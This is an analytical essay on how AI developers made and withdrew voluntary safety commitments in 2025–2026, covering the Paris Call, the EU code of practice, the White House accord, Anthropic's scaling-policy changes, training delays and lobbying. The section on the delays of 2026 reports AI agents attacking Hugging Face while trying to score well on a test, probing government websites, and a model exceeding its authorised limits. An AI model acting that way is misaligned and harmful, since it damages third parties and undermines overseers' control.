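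In the autumn of 2026, AI developers readily signed promises that committed them to little. In the Paris Call, which the French presidency announced on 9 November, they promised to disclose known risks and build in ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the announcement included no timetable or sanctions. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked effective means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that several developers accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, in December. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed both the call and the principles.

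Reputation may influence a company more than a state, because a company's employees can leave for a rival, while soldiers don't usually change armies over a treaty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when a recruit says one of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but the mechanism is plausible where skilled researchers are scarce.

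### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with it. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance by other means. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories can also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

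Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies initially signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission's list names 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but none of the best-known Chinese developers. xAI, which had called the copyright rules an overreach, signed only the safety and security chapter, so at least one developer found copyright a bigger obstacle than safety.

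Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, arguing that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI. Meta gave up the code's benefits by refusing, but it still has to obey the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual revenue. India, by contrast, has no duties under the Mine Ban Treaty because it has not joined.

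Perhaps Meta expected to prove compliance more cheaply its own way. It also had political support at home, where the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The European Commission reports that Meta did sign a separate code on AI-generated content in 2026, shortly before the Act's duty to mark such content took effect. Meta therefore seems to have objected to the first code's contents, or to how little it would gain by signing.

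### The White House accord

American developers faced no comparable federal law. In early August 2026, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to clear up confusion over the rules for frontier models. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the rules stayed private, and smaller developers were unhappy about it.

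On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team is to check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor is to check it again, and an independent committee of the board is to oversee the process.

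Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could hire a lenient auditor and still comply.

The signatories agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. They made a weaker promise on board committees, saying only that they "will aim" to have one meet by then. These dates will let outsiders check whether each company has an auditor, but not what the auditor found.

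Microsoft's chief executive attended the September meeting but did not sign, and the company's reasons are not public. Microsoft did sign the European code and the Paris Call, so it does not seem to object to voluntary promises in general.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

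Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic's promise to pause always had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. In February 2026 the company dropped the promise.

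Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Stronger measures, including security that could resist well-resourced attackers, are now recommendations that the company "cannot commit to following" alone.

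Anthropic still makes conditional promises to delay, but only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in sensitive fields. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards that Anthropic has not yet matched. If several companies are close together and one of them has weak safeguards, Anthropic does not promise to delay. That is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which a promise would matter most.

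A condition that every competitor must meet is hard to satisfy, as with the nuclear test ban. If six competitors are each independently 80 per cent likely to have strong safeguards, the chance that all six have them is about 26 per cent.

These conditions could soon apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but they are close enough that Anthropic may have to decide whether it has reached its threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July,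 kept the appendix on competitors.

Anthropic (2026) said it made the February change partly because its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the federal government had lost interest in safety rules, and one company could not achieve the highest security standards alone. Its main argument in the policy was that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

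This reasoning depends on an assumption about how the other companies would respond. If five developers each had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the combined risk would be about 4.9 per cent. If one of them paused and the risk from each of the others stayed the same, the combined risk would fall to about 3.9 per cent. The gain would disappear if the pause raised the risk from each of the other four to about 1.25 per cent.

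The case for continuing is stronger if the company that would pause is unusually careful. If its own risk were only 0.2 per cent, a rise to about 1.05 per cent among the others would cancel the benefit of pausing. This could happen if the careful company's research or example had been restraining the others. Anthropic does not estimate this effect in the policy, and it acknowledges that the situation has not yet arisen.

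Many critics were less troubled by the new policy than by what Anthropic had let people believe about the old one. One critic wrote in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy was a binding commitment. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

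Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's policy change at first, but they had already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they came to think that admitting a limit was better than keeping a promise it would not follow. They also explain that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger very expensive safeguards. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports. Those reports depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose about itself, since outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

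Anthropic could withdraw its promise much more easily than a state can leave a treaty. Its board approves changes after consulting a separate trust, and the company can publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect. It therefore need not give any notice, whereas a state must give six months' notice to leave the mine ban. Anthropic also changed the policy before reaching the levels at which the promise would have been hardest to keep, much as Finland left the mine ban while still at peace. It is therefore unknown whether Anthropic would have kept the promise at those levels.

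### The delays of 2026

The same company and its main rival delayed training or releases later that year, although no law or agreement required their competitors to do the same. OpenAI's delays followed an embarrassing failure in July, when a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to do well in a test. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, according to the Associated Press, it paused training of those models again, hours after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

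The incidents best explain OpenAI's training pauses, which came soon after them. Legal exposure and reputation are hard to separate from the incidents, because an attack on another company's computers invites both lawsuits and bad publicity. Pausing after an incident does not show that OpenAI would pause because of a risk alone. The shelved release is better evidence of restraint, since OpenAI acted on test results before the public had the model, although by then it also had a strong reason to avoid another incident.

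Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as a response to a failure of its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident had caused the delay, and that the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the attack on Hugging Face as one of two reasons for slowing down, alongside AI's growing ability to build its own successors. He urged every developer to act as if the attack had happened to it. Anthropic had disclosed less serious incidents of its own.

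The timing of Anthropic's stock market listing suggests a less flattering explanation. Its shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can confirm when training starts. The post also notes, in Anthropic's favour, that the company's October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce revenue. A false statement in the prospectus would be a legal risk, so the delay was probably real.

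The shares rose about 8 per cent on the morning of the announcement, but a major index was adding the company that day, which forces some funds to buy. The rise is therefore weak evidence about whether investors reward restraint. Amodei had earlier written that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk" of its several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

Amodei's announcement also gives a rough measure of how much rivals affect the limits a developer will accept. He wants a law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones. Acting alone, Anthropic will wait 14 days, and it can still use the model for safety and security research during that time. Amodei was willing to propose a wait four to six times as long if his rivals had to wait too. The comparison somewhat overstates his willingness to wait,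 because he gives up nothing by proposing a strict law that Congress may never pass.

The statistician Olle Häggström thinks the voluntary wait of 14 days is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Over those six generations, the voluntary wait would add 84 days, and the proposed law would add 360 to 540.

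Anthropic unilaterally offered to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company and can report what they find. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The transparency–security trade-off is milder here than between rival states, because METR does not compete with Anthropic and can sign a confidentiality agreement. Embedded evaluators could confirm a delay that people outside the company cannot see, but Amodei's plan gives them no power to stop a training run.

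Developers have therefore accepted short delays and fairly intrusive evaluation while their rivals were not bound by the same limits. They kept the power to decide when a delay ended, and no developer is publicly known to have given an independent outsider the legal right to make that decision.

### Developers and new laws

A developer that needs its rivals to be bound could ask for a law that binds them, and several large developers now do, though their record on particular bills is mixed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans, outside audits and a way to shut models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for softer enforcement, got some of the changes it wanted and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

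A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which did not require audits. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements instead. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027, and both companies welcomed the final version. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had personally helped fund a political group that campaigned against the law's sponsor. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

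OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed over a 2026 Illinois bill, which OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed. The bill would shield developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. In Europe, Mistral signed the code of practice the same summer its chief executive joined other business leaders in asking the EU to delay parts of the AI Act by two years.

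In 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 it published its own plan for a federal framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that the plan came a day after an executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of development. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Zvi) reports that he also opposes a federal law that would broadly override state laws.

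A company that mainly wants weak law should prefer voluntary promises, or one mild federal standard that replaces stricter state laws. Much of OpenAI's record up to 2025 fits this pattern, as does its position in Illinois. Its calls for mandatory rules in 2026 are a real change, but OpenAI made them when a federal law looked more likely and its agents had just caused a scandal. The calls could reflect a change of mind or an attempt to shape a law that was coming anyway.

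Some laws hurt rivals more than the company that asks for them. Anthropic had already published a safety framework when it endorsed a California law requiring one, so it had little to lose. Rules with fixed costs burden small developers more, and those developers had reason to worry when their largest competitors met privately with the government. Amodei's plan includes export controls that would also hold back Chinese companies.

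The proposed waiting period is harder to explain by self-interest. It would most restrict the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic, and give the others time to catch up. Williams and Freund complained in March 2026 that Anthropic was not pressing for regulation as hard as its own argument about competition required. The November proposal partly addresses that complaint, and together with the company's opposition in Illinois, it suggests that Anthropic's support for binding rules is at least partly sincere. Meta has given less evidence of sincerity. It opposed SB 1047 and refused the European safety code, but signed the White House accord, which no court can enforce.

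### What a government can do that a treaty cannot

The most serious weakness in using states to predict how companies will behave is that a government can compel a company, while no one can compel a great power to join a treaty. A legislature can bind all the developers in its territory on the same day. Courts, fines and searches also make rivals' compliance much more certain than a treaty can, so a company that would accept a limit if its rivals did has less reason to refuse.

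When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its plans. In return, it accepted that a safety committee of its controlling non-profit could halt the release of a model. The committee is part of OpenAI's own organisation, so it is not an independent check, but the company made the commitment to public officials with legal powers over it.

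Developers also need governments because companies cannot make agreements as freely as states can. Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. He still wants companies to set voluntary standards while they wait for laws, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

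Developers can resist a government's rules by lobbying or by keeping a product out of the country. Armies and public services may also come to rely on their models, which would make officials reluctant to interrupt their use. But a company still has far less freedom to refuse binding commitments than a great power has to refuse a treaty, because a determined government can close its market, seize records or prosecute executives.

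The harder question is whether the government wants to use that power. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the United States will stick to self-regulation for now. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump rejected the idea and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Congress could bind all six signatories of the White House accord with one law, but not their Chinese competitors. American legislators would then have the same choice the companies have now, whether to accept an expensive limit that does not bind a rival.
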